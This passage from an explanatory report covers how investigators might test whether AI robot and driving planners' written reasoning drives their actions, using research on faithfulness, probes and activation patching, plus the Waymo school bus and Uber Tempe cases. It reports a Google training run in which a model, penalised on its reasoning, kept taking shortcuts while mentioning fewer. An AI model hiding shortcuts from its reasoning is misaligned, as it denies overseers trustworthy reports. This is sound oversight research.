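Each pair scores 1 if consistent and 0 if not, and the result is the product of the five scores, so a single mismatch makes it 0. Faithful reasoning provably always passes if the checks are accurate. But a model can also pass by writing a consistent account while computing the action in some other way. The planner's sentence about the empty jug matches both the perception report and the order, so it would pass this kind of test even if "be quick" was the real reason for skipping the check.

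Much written reasoning fails even the weaker test. Only 27.7% of one model's answers passed all five checks on about 20,000 driving scenes from Germany. Extra training that rewarded consistency raised the share to 61.4%. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro checked the answers. On a sample, it had agreed with the majority of four human annotators in 87 to 95% of cases, depending on the pair.

### Changing the reasoning and watching the action

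Two groups tried the strict test on DeepThinkVLA, an action model that writes a short text before each batch of ten movements, and got different results.

In *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions*, Trinh, Azam and colleagues (2026) used ten simulated tasks set in the same scene, so the robot could identify the task only from the words. They replaced object names in the instruction, the reasoning or both. For example, "turn on the stove" became "turn on the cream cheese box".

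| Instruction | Written reasoning | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | The model's own | 97.3% |
| Correct | Names the wrong objects | 76.5% |
| Names the wrong objects | The model's own, from that instruction | 11.5% |
| Names the wrong objects | Correct | 59.3% |

When the instruction was wrong, correct reasoning raised the success rate from 11.5% to 59.3%, and it helped in all ten tasks. The reasoning text must therefore have influenced the robot's movements, but it did not fully control them. Trinh and colleagues had predicted that correct reasoning would bring success to within 5 to 15 percentage points of the normal rate, but it remained 38 points below that.

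In *When Reasoning Helps Action*, Karnik, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that changing a robot's written reasoning had almost no effect on its success. The robot completed 86% of 100 simulated runs with its own reasoning, 89% with corrected reasoning, 90% with gibberish and 91% with no reasoning. Reversing the stated action, for instance from "grasp" to "release", also gave 91%. None of these differences was statistically significant. The altered text changed the gripper's commands in 19 to 27% of the batches where it was used, but it did not shift the arm's movements in the direction the new words indicated.

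In a larger test of 1,509 runs, Karnik and colleagues used a second model to steer DeepThinkVLA towards correct statements as it wrote. DeepThinkVLA's statements about whether it was holding an object went from 69.3% to 90.2% correct. Its success rate barely changed, from 78.9% to 78.3%, with 68 failures becoming successes and 77 successes becoming failures.

The choice of tasks probably explains much of the disagreement. Trinh and colleagues chose tasks in which only language identifies the goal. In three other groups of tasks, where the scene reveals more about the goal, replacing the names in the reasoning lowered success by only 3.2 to 6.2 points, and a test of 100 runs could easily miss an effect of that size. An investigator therefore shouldn't rely on a general verdict that a model's reasoning is or isn't faithful. The text may have had little influence on what the arm picked up if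 the jug was the only thing on the table, but it could have determined which object the arm went for if the table was crowded.

Reasoning can also have more influence in some models than in others. Karnik and colleagues tested Alpamayo 1.5, an action model for driving. Approaching a yellow left-turn arrow, the model wrote that the light for traffic going straight on was green and that it should accelerate. When the researchers substituted a correct description, it planned to slow towards a stop. In 300 difficult simulated drives, steering the model towards correct reasoning cut the share that had a collision from 15.3% to 10.7%. Across all 888 drives, the share fell only from 16.2% to 15.3%, which could be due to chance.

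For planners, the closest evidence comes from software agents. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) combined the message from one decision with the opening of the reasoning from another decision, which had led to a different action. Across 396 such pairs, the action that matched the transplanted reasoning had an average probability of 0.60 to 0.67, depending on how much of the reasoning the researchers used. The action that matched the message had a probability of 0.13 to 0.17.

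An investigator could run the same test on the jug incident by sending the planner its original message with the reasoning changed to "The jug may be full". If the planner then usually orders the check, its written statement about the jug probably influenced the order. The test would not show why the planner wrote "empty", or whether something it never wrote down also influenced the order.

### Changing the scene

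Researchers can also change the scene rather than the text and see whether the reasoning and the action both change. Foutter and colleagues used an image generator to insert hazards such as a fire, a falling cyclist or an oncoming car into 66 driving scenes, then had Gemini judge the responses.

| Model | Reasoning responded | Path responded | Both, and connected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpamayo 1.5 | 16.9% | 15.4% | 4.6% |
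| Model rewarded for consistency | 18.2% | 31.8% | 7.6% |

The last column amounts to about three scenes for Alpamayo and five for the second model, too few to tell which is better. The gap between the columns is more informative, because it shows that when the second model's path did respond to a hazard, its reasoning usually didn't give the hazard as the reason. An investigator who searched the text for a mention of the hazard would often wrongly conclude that the model had missed it.

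The opposite mistake is also possible. In a scene with an inserted cyclist, Alpamayo wrote that it would yield, then steered without slowing down. Another model wrote that it should slow down but planned to speed up. Someone reading only the text might look for a fault in the brakes. Foutter and colleagues treat these results as a rough indication, because none of the models had been trained on AI-generated images.

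A human annotator judged the reasoning of two versions of Alpamayo on 200 driving samples. One version was from before reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards good results, and the other was from after it. The later version often planned a more accurate path even when its reasoning was no better, and sometimes when it was worse. A planner's good safety record is therefore weak evidence that its explanations are true.

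### When the plan is right and the movement is wrong

A model can also write a correct plan and then fail to carry it out. In *Do What You Say*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2025) trained an action model to write its next step before moving. On familiar simulated tasks, its plans were correct every time, and most failures came from the movements. In one example, the model planned to pick up a can of soup but grasped the cream cheese.

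To fix this, the researchers generated ten possible movements for each written step and simulated each one. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, compared the final image from each simulation with the plan, and the robot carried out the first movement that matched. This raised the success rate on familiar tasks by 8%, to between 94 and 97%. When the researchers changed the background and the camera's viewpoint, the success rate was only 45%, though still well above that of the other methods they tested.

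The same procedure could help after an accident. An investigator could give the action model the same written step, "carry the jug to the sink", with the original images, and have it generate 100 movements. If 90 of them spilled the water in a good simulator, the model could not reliably carry out that step. If only two did, the accident was a rare outcome of a step the model could usually perform.

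Karnik and colleagues measured how often DeepThinkVLA's gripper moved in the way the model had written that it would. After the model wrote that it would grasp or release something, the fingers moved the right way in 9.0% of cases, the wrong way in 14.9% and hardly at all in 76.1%. In some of the cases with little movement, the arm may still have been on its way to the object. Movement in the wrong direction is harder to explain. After the model wrote that it would release something, the gripper closed in 23.7% of cases and opened in 8.7%. If an action model had written "hold the jug firmly", an investigator would still need the controller's record to check what the gripper did.

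### How training can remove the evidence

Developers can make a model's written reasoning less useful by training the model on what it writes there. In *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (2026), Google described a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to a model's written reasoning. The number of shortcuts that the model discussed fell by 61%, but the share of its shortcuts that it did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Google gave this as an example of why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

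A robot manufacturer could cause the same problem with good intentions. If it penalised a planner for writing "I'll skip the check to save time", the planner might learn to leave out the sentence but still skip the check. The log of the jug incident would then contain harmless reasoning and the same dangerous order. An investigator should ask how the developer trained the planner, including whether the training ever rewarded or penalised its written reasoning.

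### Four ways to examine internal activity

A neural network turns its input into long lists of numbers and transforms them in stages. Engineers call these stages layers, but they are unrelated to the layers of a robot. The numbers at each stage are the model's internal activity, and researchers have several methods for finding out what they represent.

A **probe** is a simple statistical model that predicts a fact from a model's internal activity. An investigator could show a planner 1,000 pictures of jugs, 500 full and 500 empty, and train a probe on its activity for 800 of them. If the probe then identifies 95% of the other 200 correctly, the activity contains information about whether the jug is full. *Which Hand Was Late?* (2026) uses probes to compare the information inside a model with the model's own explanation of a robot's failure. If a probe indicated "full" for the picture from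 the accident but the planner had written "empty", the planner would have had the information but failed to use it in its answer.

A probe can also find information that has no influence on the action. In *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026) could identify the kind of instruction, such as a normal or an empty one, from action models' internal activity with more than 99% accuracy. But the models often produced much the same movements whatever the instruction.

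**Sparse features.** A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites a model's internal activity as a combination of a few features chosen from thousands. Researchers then look for what each feature responds to. One might be active whenever a picture contains an open container of liquid. To test whether that feature affects the robot's behavior, an investigator could switch it off and see whether the robot still avoids carrying full jugs past people.

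A negative result from this test means little. Grant and colleagues found that switching off single features had no effect in 28% to 92% of the combinations of concept and task, probably because several features represented the same concept. The rewriting can also lose essential information. In one version, which averaged the activity over a batch of movements, the rewritten activity preserved more than 95% of the variation in the averaged data, but the robot's success rate fell from 89.9% to 3.3%.

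**Activation patching.** This method copies internal activity from one run into another to test whether it causes a given output. Suppose the planner orders a check with probability 0.9 when perception reports "full" and 0.1 when it reports "empty". An investigator runs the "empty" case again, but at one stage replaces its activity with the activity from the "full" case. The effect is

effect = M(with the copied activity) − M(without it),

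where M is the probability of a check. If the probability rises to 0.7, the effect is 0.6, and the activity at that stage carries much of the information that determines the order. The investigator has to repeat the run for each stage or position.

**Attribution patching.** This is a cheaper estimate of the same effect:

effect ≈ (a₁ − a₀) · g,

where a₀ is the activity in the run under study, a₁ is the activity to copy in and g is the rate at which M changes with each number in a₀. If copying would raise one number from 1 to 3, and each unit adds 0.1 to the probability of a check, the estimate is 0.2. Two ordinary runs and one calculation of the rates cover the whole model. But the formula assumes a straight-line relationship. If the probability jumps once the number passes 2, the true effect could be 0.6.

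### What happened when researchers changed action models from inside

In *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025), Häon, Stocking and colleagues looked for neurons associated with words such as "fast", "slow", "high" and "low", then set groups of these neurons to a fixed level of activity while the model ran. In simulated tasks with the model OpenVLA, activating the "fast" group made the arm move 27.7% further on average than activating the "slow" group.

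Häon and colleagues also tried the method with π0-FAST, a different action model, on a real arm. Activating "low" neurons made the arm carry a toy closer to the table, and activating "slow" neurons made the model predict slower movements. Activating "high" or "fast" neurons made little difference. Adding the same words to the instruction had less effect than activating the neurons. An investigator could use this method to test whether "be quick" had reached the action model and made the arm move faster. However, the labels are approximate. The researchers warn that a group of "slow" neurons might combine "slow and careful" with "slow and stuck".

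Grant and colleagues made a much larger change by recording an action model's activity during one task and copying it into the model, step by step, while the robot faced a different scene and had a different instruction. In 1,968 simulated episodes with π0.5, a model from the company Physical Intelligence, the robot's movements resembled the recorded task rather than the instructed one in 99.6% of the clear comparisons. The figure was 57.0% for GR00T N1.5 and 52.1% for SmolVLA, so a result from one action model may not hold for another.

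They repeated this on a real arm running π0.5. When they copied in the activity for stacking blocks, the arm stacked blocks in 26 of 26 runs, although the instruction was to put a soft toy in a bowl. The reverse worked in 18 of 26 runs. Without copied activity, the arm never did the wrong task in 49 runs, and with random changes of the same size it did so once in 48. Like a placebo rerun, these controls show that disturbing the model is not enough to produce the effect.

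The researchers then moved the object by 10 to 15 cm. With copied activity, the arm reached for the old position in all 50 runs and closed even if nothing was there. The copied activity therefore specified a place rather than an object. Without copied activity, the arm went to the object's new position, so it doesn't normally ignore its cameras.

Grant and colleagues also removed the instruction to measure how much it mattered. The table gives success rates with the correct instruction and with none.

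| Model | Scene suggests the task | Only words identify the task |
|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 91.0% → 31.6% | 92.6% → 5.8% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 100.0% → 96.0% | 98.0% → 12.0% |
| X-VLA | 100.0% → 60.0% | 94.0% → 10.0% |
| GR00T N1.5 | 93.0% → 70.0% | 97.0% → 0.0% |

These models depended on language mainly when the scene left the task unclear. A fifth model, SmolVLA, was an exception, falling from 89.2% to 0% even where the scene suggested the task. A model that depends on language can still misunderstand it. When told not to do a task, π0.5 completed it in 29 of 30 runs. If a planner sent such a model the instruction "do not carry the jug past the resident", the arm might do so anyway. The planner's order would look safe in the log, and the fault would lie in passing a prohibition to a model that could not follow it.

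In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, Wulff and Cangelosi (2026) made smaller changes to the wording. They gave π0.5 and GR00T N1.7 altered instructions for 10,000 moments from recorded simulated tasks. Some used synonyms or more general words, some reversed a direction, some named an object that wasn't there, and some were empty. They then used both kinds of patching to find where in each model the wording affected the predicted movement.

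Both models reacted strongly to reversed directions, such as "left" instead of "right", and to empty instructions. They reacted much less to synonyms or absent objects. If someone asked for a cup that wasn't on the table, a robot directed by such a model might therefore reach for whatever it would have picked up anyway. Wulff and Cangelosi compared the predictions with the original demonstrations and did not test them on a robot, so their results show that the words influenced the predicted movements, but not that the models understood the words.

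They compared activation patching with attribution patching, which estimates the same effects with less computation. For GR00T N1.7, the estimates closely followed the activation patching results, with a correlation of 0.95, but for π0.5 the correlation was only 0.09. With reversed directions, some estimates for π0.5 were near zero or slightly positive where the measured effect was strongly negative. An investigator who used only attribution patching on π0.5 could have identified the wrong part of the model.

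### What an investigator would need

Patching changes a model's activity partway through a run, so the investigator needs either the model's weights or a developer who will run the tests. Anyone can download OpenVLA, but a manufacturer will often have trained it further for its own robot, and the public copy may then behave differently. A developer that runs the tests has an interest in the outcome, so the investigator should specify the tests and the criteria for judging the results in advance.

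The inputs have to be exact, including the full message, the original images, the robot's joint readings and the verbatim text of any earlier reasoning, because a summary of the reasoning would not be enough for a substitution test. Some action models also start from random numbers each time they generate a movement. For their copying tests on the real arm, Grant and colleagues reused the random numbers from the recorded run.

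As in a replay, investigators have to examine the version of the model that ran on the day of the incident, because a probe that is accurate on one version may be inaccurate on the next. Häon and colleagues found that further training on a particular robot's data changed which movements the neurons were associated with, and that a neuron's meaning could shift between models and tasks.

Finally, the method needs a known error rate on that model. The monitor that Karnik and colleagues built for DeepThinkVLA shows why, although it reads the images and the text and not the internal activity. It flagged 83.6% of incorrect statements and wrongly flagged 13.4% of correct ones, as judged by another language model. The share of its flags that are right is

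0.836p / (0.836p + 0.134(1 − p)),

where p is the share of statements that are incorrect. In the test p was 42.8%, so 82% of flags were right. On a more reliable robot with 5% incorrect statements, the same monitor would be right in only 25% of its flags.

Developers are still cautious about tools that look inside a model. In Anthropic's *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026), Jack Lindsey wrote that fully explaining a model's mechanisms had proved difficult, but that translating internal activity into text was proving tractable. Anthropic already runs monitors based on such tools in production, but the team does not consider the tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. An investigator should be at least as cautious about treating a translation such as "the jug is probably empty" as proof of why someone was scalded.

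An investigator could measure a method's error rates by fault injection. A colleague would prepare 100 runs in which the planner skips the check, 50 because of a planted instruction to save time and 50 for other known reasons. The investigator would then apply the method without knowing which were which. If the method detected the planted instruction in 45 of the 50 runs that had it, and wrongly reported it in 10 of the 50 that didn't, its miss rate would be 10% and its false alarm rate 20%.

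## When the human instruction may be at fault

If the planner skipped the check because of the words "be quick", the manufacturer might argue that the care worker caused the scald. The usual term for this, human error, covers several different faults, some of which belong to someone other than the person who spoke to the robot.

### Six faults behind the phrase "human error"

The examples in this table are variations on the jug incident.

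| Fault | Example | Record that would identify it |
|---|---|---|
| The request is wrong or dangerous | A care worker tells the robot to hand the jug of hot water to a resident who cannot hold it | The recording or typed text, and evidence of what the speaker knew |
| The request is ambiguous | "Take the jug away", with two jugs on the table | The words, and the camera image from that moment |
| Speech recognition mishears a correct request | "Don't clear the table" becomes "clear the table" | The sound recording beside the transcript |
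| The company that installed the robot wrote a bad standing instruction | "Never interrupt staff with questions" | The complete message to the planner, with the author and version of each standing instruction |
| A person answers the robot's own question wrongly | The robot asks whether the jug is empty, and a worker who hasn't looked says yes | The question, the answer, their times, and what the person could see |
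| The planner takes other text as a command | A visitor's note on the table reads "everything to the sink, please" | The camera image and the planner's full input, with the source of each passage |

A transcript alone cannot reveal a mishearing, because it contains only the words the speech software produced. Some planners, such as Gemini Robotics ER 2, can accept audio directly, so there may be no transcript. An investigator could then send the planner the recording in some runs and the correct words as text in others. If the planner gives the robot the wrong order only when it receives the recording, it probably misheard.

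Standing instructions are easy to overlook. The care worker may never have seen them, and if the log recorded only the spoken words, the installer's mistake would look like the care worker's.

Someone may have left the note on the table innocently or to misuse the robot. The planner's fault is the same in both cases, since it treated something in the scene as an order from a person entitled to give one. The writer's intention matters for liability, but investigators would usually have to establish it from evidence outside the robot. They can identify the planner's fault only if the log separates the user's request, the standing instructions and any text from the scene.

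A faulty request doesn't clear the planner, because a good planner should sometimes ask a question or refuse.

### How planners handle ambiguous requests

Yeke, Temirel and colleagues (2026), in *The Yes-Man Syndrome*, gave six models 6,069 requests that a robot should not carry out as worded. Each came with a photograph of a real scene. Some requests named an object that wasn't there, some could refer to several objects, and others were impossible or contradictory. The right response was to hold back or ask for clarification. The best model did so for 39.0% of the requests, the worst for 9.2%, and Gemini Robotics ER 1.6, an earlier version of Google's planner, for 16.5%.

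The models did worst when a request fitted several objects. They held back on 41.3% of requests for a missing object but on only 2.6% of these ambiguous ones, where they usually picked one of the objects. If someone said "take the jug away" with two jugs on the table, the log would probably show a definite order to remove one of them and no sign that the request was unclear. More reasoning didn't help, and GPT-5.4 held back less often at higher reasoning settings.

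Changing the standing instructions had a much larger effect. For 1,000 of the requests, Yeke and colleagues added a policy telling the planner when to hold back. The rate rose from 18.2% to 90.8% for Gemini Robotics ER 1.6 and from 15.4% to 88.3% for GPT-5.4 Mini. An installer who leaves out such a policy could therefore contribute to an accident that looks like the speaker's fault. But every request in the test called for holding back, so a planner that refused everything would have scored 100%. The results don't show how often the policy would make a robot question a clear request.

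An installer can also make a robot's questions useless by setting up an automatic reply to them. The household system that Nam and colleagues tested could ask the user for missing details. In ten ambiguous tasks, such as fetching a book without being told which one, it reached the goal eight times when a person answered its questions. It reached the goal once when it got only an automatic reply with the instruction to make reasonable assumptions. In ten impossible tasks, it asked for clarification in nine and planned for the wrong target in the other.

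An instruction can leave out details without being at fault. *AmbiK* (2025), a collection of ambiguous kitchen requests, sorts them into matters of preference, common sense and safety. Only the speaker can say which cup a resident prefers, but someone who asks a robot to clear a table can reasonably expect it to know that dirty plates go in the sink and that a full jug needs care.

### Harmless words, dangerous plans

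A clear and harmless request can lead to a dangerous plan. *Using large language models for embodied planning introduces systematic safety risks* (Zhang, Qu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of telling a robot to put down a knife because a child is nearby. A planner that puts the knife on the table follows the instruction literally but leaves the knife within the child's reach. Putting it in a drawer would satisfy the request safely.

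They built 12,279 tasks of this kind. Each has a formal rule for what counts as dangerous, so a program can check any plan without a human or a language model judging it. The planners received a description of the situation but not the rule. The model that was best at planning failed to produce a workable plan in only 0.4% of tasks, but its plans were dangerous in about 28%. Across 23 models, the results closely fitted

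S ≈ F × A,

where S is the share of tasks completed safely, F the share completed at all and A the share in which the plan avoided the danger, whether or not it would have worked. For GPT-5 at its highest reasoning setting, F was 99.5% and A was 81.4%, which gives 81%. Among 18 models with public weights, F ranged from 0.4% to 99.3%, while A stayed between 38% and 57%. The larger models completed more tasks safely mainly because they completed more tasks.

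Models also tended to fail on safety when the safe plan needed more actions than the dangerous one. The check in the jug incident is one such extra action. When a planner turns an ordinary request into a dangerous plan, an investigator should look for a fault in the planner before blaming the speaker.

### Requests that a planner should refuse

Azeem, Hundt and colleagues (2024) reported in *LLM-Driven Robots Risk Enacting Discrimination, Violence, and Unlawful Actions* that every model they evaluated failed early tests with openly harmful requests. For example, models accepted instructions to take away people's mobility aids. They also accepted instructions from speakers who meant no harm but misspoke in a way that would cause an accident.

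In *Refusals That Bend* (2026), Gemini Robotics ER 2, given written safety rules, refused 846 of 1,121 requests that the test set's creators had labelled unsafe. It did not refuse the other 275, or about 25%. An investigator who finds a dangerous request in the log should therefore look for a fault in the planner, which did not refuse it, as well as in the request.

### The school bus in Austin

An incident in Austin, Texas, shows how hard it can be to judge a person's wrong answer to a robot's question. The incident involved a driverless Waymo car rather than a robot directed by a language model, but a planner that asks people for help could fail in a similar way.

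The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) set out the facts in March 2026 in a preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). At about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January, in clear daylight, a westbound school bus stopped to pick up pupils on a road with no central divider. Its red lights were flashing and its two stop arms were out, and Texas law requires drivers to stop for these signals. Then:

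1. The Waymo car, heading east with nobody inside, was the first vehicle to stop.
2. Three other cars passed the bus in the westbound lane beside it.
3. The Waymo car sent a remote worker the question "is this a school bus with active signals?"
4. Another car passed the bus, this time heading east.
5. The worker, in Novi, Michigan, answered "No".
6. The Waymo car drove past the bus with the stop arms still out, and the car behind it followed.

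There was no crash. The NTSB had not found that human error was the cause, but two days after the report came out, a trade magazine ran the headline *NTSB Determines Human Error Led to Waymo's Illegal School Bus Passing* (School Bus Fleet, 2026). According to the article itself, the agency has yet to determine the probable cause.

The NTSB was still investigating in November, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026). In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, the driverless-car safety specialist Phil Koopman expected the final report to take 12 to 24 months and warned against trying to anticipate its findings. Until the report comes out, investigators can only list what may have contributed to the incidents.

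The question may have been unclear. It combined two facts, that the vehicle was a school bus and that its signals were active, so "No" could deny either. It didn't mention the stop arms. The preliminary report doesn't say whether the worker could have answered "I can't tell".

It also does not describe what the worker saw. Flashing lights are dark part of the time, so a still image might have shown them unlit. If the worker saw other cars pass the bus, that might also have suggested that the signals were off. Waymo says in its letter to Senator Edward Markey (2026) that it measures remote workers' performance by correctness and handling time. Pressure to answer fast could affect a person much as the words "be quick" may have affected the planner.

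*Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, asks whether the worker had a US driving licence and whether a slow connection had delayed the images. Neither seems a likely explanation. The report's concern about licences is mainly with Waymo's workers in the Philippines, and this worker was in Michigan. Waymo puts the typical one-way delay for its US centres at 150 milliseconds. The car had stopped for the bus before it sent the question, so an image a fraction of a second old would probably have shown the same signals.

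The senator's office also asks why the car followed the wrong answer. The car's software had stopped it before any human was involved, which suggests that it had at least partly recognised the situation. According to Waymo, the software can reject a worker's advice and should refuse unsafe paths. But the lane past the bus may have been clear, and if so, a check for collisions would not have shown that the answer was wrong. An investigator trying to find out why the car followed the answer would need the software's estimates of whether the stop arms were out, both before and after the "No".

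### What the earlier violations add

Waymo's cars had passed stopped school buses before. When the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) opened an inquiry in October 2025, it thought similar incidents had very likely already happened. The following month, an NHTSA email to Waymo, *School Bus Follow Up Austin* (Topka, 2025), cited 19 documented incidents in Austin.

In December 2025 Waymo recalled 3,067 vehicles to update their software. The defect could make a car pass a school bus after slowing or stopping, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). The car in the January incident did the same, although Waymo had reported finishing the update on 17 November. Bot Mutiny reports that in November 2026 NHTSA said most of the incidents it had identified happened after that date. NHTSA opened a new inquiry into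 whether the update was adequate and what caused the later incidents. Waymo says it has received no citations since March.

This history doesn't prove that the software caused the January incident, just as a planner's general record can't prove what it did on one occasion. But if cars also passed buses without a wrong answer from a remote worker, better answers would solve only part of the problem. An investigator would need to know how many of the incidents involved a remote worker.

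The Austin school district had earlier asked Waymo to stop operating while pupils were getting on and off buses, and Koopman writes that the company refused. The January incident happened during a morning pick-up, so it would not have occurred if Waymo had agreed. The refusal was a human decision and a but-for cause of the incident, although the headline's "human error" referred only to the worker. The worker's "No" was also a but-for cause if a "Yes" would have kept the car where it was.

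### A rewording test

An investigator can test whether the wording was at fault in three steps:

1. Reword the instruction or question so that it is clearer but adds no new facts and doesn't give away the right action.
2. Rerun the task many times with the original wording and many times with the new wording.
3. Give competent people the original words and the same view, without telling them what happened, and ask what they would do.

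The third step matters because a planner may be sensitive to words that would mislead nobody else. The two results together suggest where to look:

| | Most people would have made the same mistake | Most people would have acted safely |
|---|---|---|
| **New wording prevents the mistake** | The original wording was at fault | The planner handled adequate wording badly |
| **New wording makes no difference** | The people and the planner probably received the same false or missing information | The fault is probably in the planner or a lower layer, whatever the wording |

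In the Austin case, the question went to a person, so the rerun would use people too. An investigator could show the worker's original images to two groups of trained remote workers. One group would get the original question and the other would get "Are the red lights flashing, or is a stop arm out?" If most people in only the second group answered correctly, the wording would be at fault. If most people in both groups answered correctly, the worker probably made an individual mistake. If most people in both groups answered incorrectly, the images were probably inadequate. Waymo says it logs every exchange between a worker and a car, so it should have the question and answer, but the test also needs the images.

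### Testing "be quick"

For the jug incident, the investigator needs only the planner and the exact message it received at 2.0 s. The results below are invented.

| Request in the message | Planner orders the check |
|---|---|
| "Clear the table, and be quick" | 12 of 100 runs |
| "Clear the table" | 81 of 100 |
| "Clear the table within the next five minutes" | 78 of 100 |

Removing "and be quick" raises the rate by 69 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 10, so the phrase influenced the planner. The third version still includes a request for speed, but with a time limit that leaves room for a check. With that version, the planner orders nearly as many checks as it does when speed isn't mentioned. The planner seems to have treated the vague "be quick" as permission to skip steps.

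The investigator then gives 20 care workers the original request, the camera image, the report of "empty" at 0.58 and the checking rule. Suppose 18 say they would look in the jug first. A competent person would then have taken "be quick" to mean working fast without skipping safety checks, so the result belongs in the top right cell of the table. The manufacturer should change the planner or its standing instructions, for example by stating that a request for speed never cancels a check. Asking care workers to choose their words more carefully would be a much weaker remedy.

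The care workers should see only the camera image. Someone at the table might notice steam that the camera could not pick up, and investigators would then fault the planner for missing something it could not detect.

The test also doesn't show whether the care worker should have said more. They may have known that the jug held hot water and not mentioned it. If the installer had trained staff to warn the robot about hot liquids, leaving out the warning could be a breach of duty. If the installer had only told staff to speak to the robot as they would to a colleague, the care worker would be hard to fault for saying "be quick".

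## How real accidents with robots and driverless vehicles were investigated

If a care-home robot scalded a resident, several organisations might investigate, and they could report different causes from the same data because they would be asking different questions. The manufacturer would want to know what to repair. A workplace inspector would check whether the care home had broken safety rules, and the resident's lawyers would look for someone who owed compensation. A public safety agency, if one had authority over such robots, would try to prevent similar accidents.

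Some of the most detailed public findings about automated machines concern driverless cars. As far as the published accounts show, no language-model planner directed any of the machines in the accidents below. Robots with such planners may have injured people elsewhere, and agencies may have investigated those injuries. Driverless cars are a useful comparison because, like these robots, they have perception software, software that chooses the next movement, brakes and steering that carry it out, and often a person who is supposed to step in.

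### How a safety investigation proceeds

The NTSB, which is investigating the school bus incident in Austin, also investigated the death of a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018. *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) explains that the agency determines the probable cause of an accident and recommends ways to prevent others, but does not assign fault or liability. US law also bars people from using any part of an NTSB report in a civil claim for damages over the accident, so a company has less reason to fear that the agency's conclusions will make it lose a lawsuit.

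The Tempe investigation took 20 months:

1. Investigators obtained the data. Uber, which was testing the car, handed over recordings of the whole trip. Most of the readings from the car's original Volvo control units duplicated Uber's, so investigators could check one set against the other.
2. They built a timeline. At their request, Uber played back the sensor data from the seconds before the crash, and they noted what the software had detected, predicted and ordered at each moment.
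3. Specialists wrote factual reports on separate subjects. One group, with its own chairman, wrote the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, and other reports covered the car, the company's operations and the video.
4. They tested possible explanations. They ruled out the operator's training, fatigue and the car's mechanical condition, and Volvo simulated what its own braking system would have done.
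5. The agency released more than 400 pages of evidence before its board met, according to Insurance Journal's *New NTSB Report in Fatal Crash in Arizona Involving Autonomous Vehicle* (2019).
6. The board adopted a probable cause and recommendations on 19 November 2019. In a letter the following month, the NTSB (2019) asked the head of NHTSA to respond within 90 days.

The agency also brings in companies and public bodies as parties to an investigation. Often only the company that built a driving system can explain its logs, but it also has an interest in the outcome. Records the company does not control, such as data from another manufacturer's control units or a passer-by's video, are therefore especially valuable as evidence. An investigation of the jug incident might need the robot's manufacturer, the planner's developer and the care home as parties, and each could have reason to blame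 another.

Other kinds of inquiry have different aims:

| Inquiry | Main question | Common limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Safety investigation | Why did this happen, and what would prevent another? | It can take years and does not settle who should pay |
| Workplace inspection | Did the employer break a safety rule? | The public summary may not explain why the machine moved |
| Company inquiry | Whatever the company asks | The company sets the scope |
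| Lawsuit | Who is liable, and for how much? | A settlement can keep the evidence private |

These inquiries often overlap. While the NTSB was preparing for its board meeting on the Tempe crash, county prosecutors were considering charges against the car's operator, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

### Tempe: a pedestrian whom the software detected but never recognised

At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, Elaine Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, away from any crosswalk. An Uber test car, a Volvo with Uber's driving system added, hit and killed her at 39 mph. An operator sat in the driver's seat to supervise the system. The NTSB reconstructed what the software had made of Herzberg as the car approached:

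| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary | None |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary | None |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane | None |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and unknown | Switches between the two paths | None |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary | None |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane | None |
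| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane | Plans to steer round it |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Holds back braking for one second |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Sounds an alert and plans to slow gradually |

The sensors had detected Herzberg in time, and the system reported no component failures. The problem was in how the software used its classifications to predict her path. Whenever an object's label changed, the software discarded the object's earlier positions. Without them it had no movement to predict a path from, so it usually treated the object as stationary. When a label lasted, the software assumed that a vehicle or bicycle would keep to its lane. As a result, it did not predict that Herzberg would be in front of the car until 1.5 seconds before impact. An investigator who had only the final label, "bicycle", might have thought that perception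 had worked fairly well.

A rough calculation from the recorded speeds shows that the car could have stopped before reaching Herzberg if the software had predicted her path correctly 2.6 seconds before impact and braked promptly. At that moment the car was about 50 m from the point of impact, travelling at 19.9 m/s. Uber limited automatic braking to 7 m/s² and let it increase by at most 5 m/s² each second. The brakes would have needed 7/5 = 1.4 seconds to reach the limit, during which the car would have covered 26 m and slowed to 15 m/s. It would then have stopped in another 15²/(2 × 7) = 16 m, for a total of 42 m.

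By 1.2 seconds before impact, the car could not have stopped within the software's braking limits. Uber had designed the system to hold back braking for one second in an emergency, while the software checked the hazard or the operator took over, because the company worried that false alarms would cause violent braking. This delay was probably not a but-for cause of the collision, since the car would still have hit Herzberg at roughly 31 to 35 mph if it had started braking at once within the same limits. The delay may have made the injuries worse. The limits mattered more, because the software would not brake at full force just to soften a crash it could no longer avoid. The NTSB found that this design had increased the risk of testing on public roads.

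Uber relied on the operator in such an emergency, but the system gave her no alert when the one-second delay began. A camera inside the car showed her looking down towards the bottom of the centre console, where she had put her phone, for 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads. She looked down six seconds before impact and looked up about one second before it. The phone was out of the camera's view, but Fortune (2019) reported that she was watching a video on a mobile device. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

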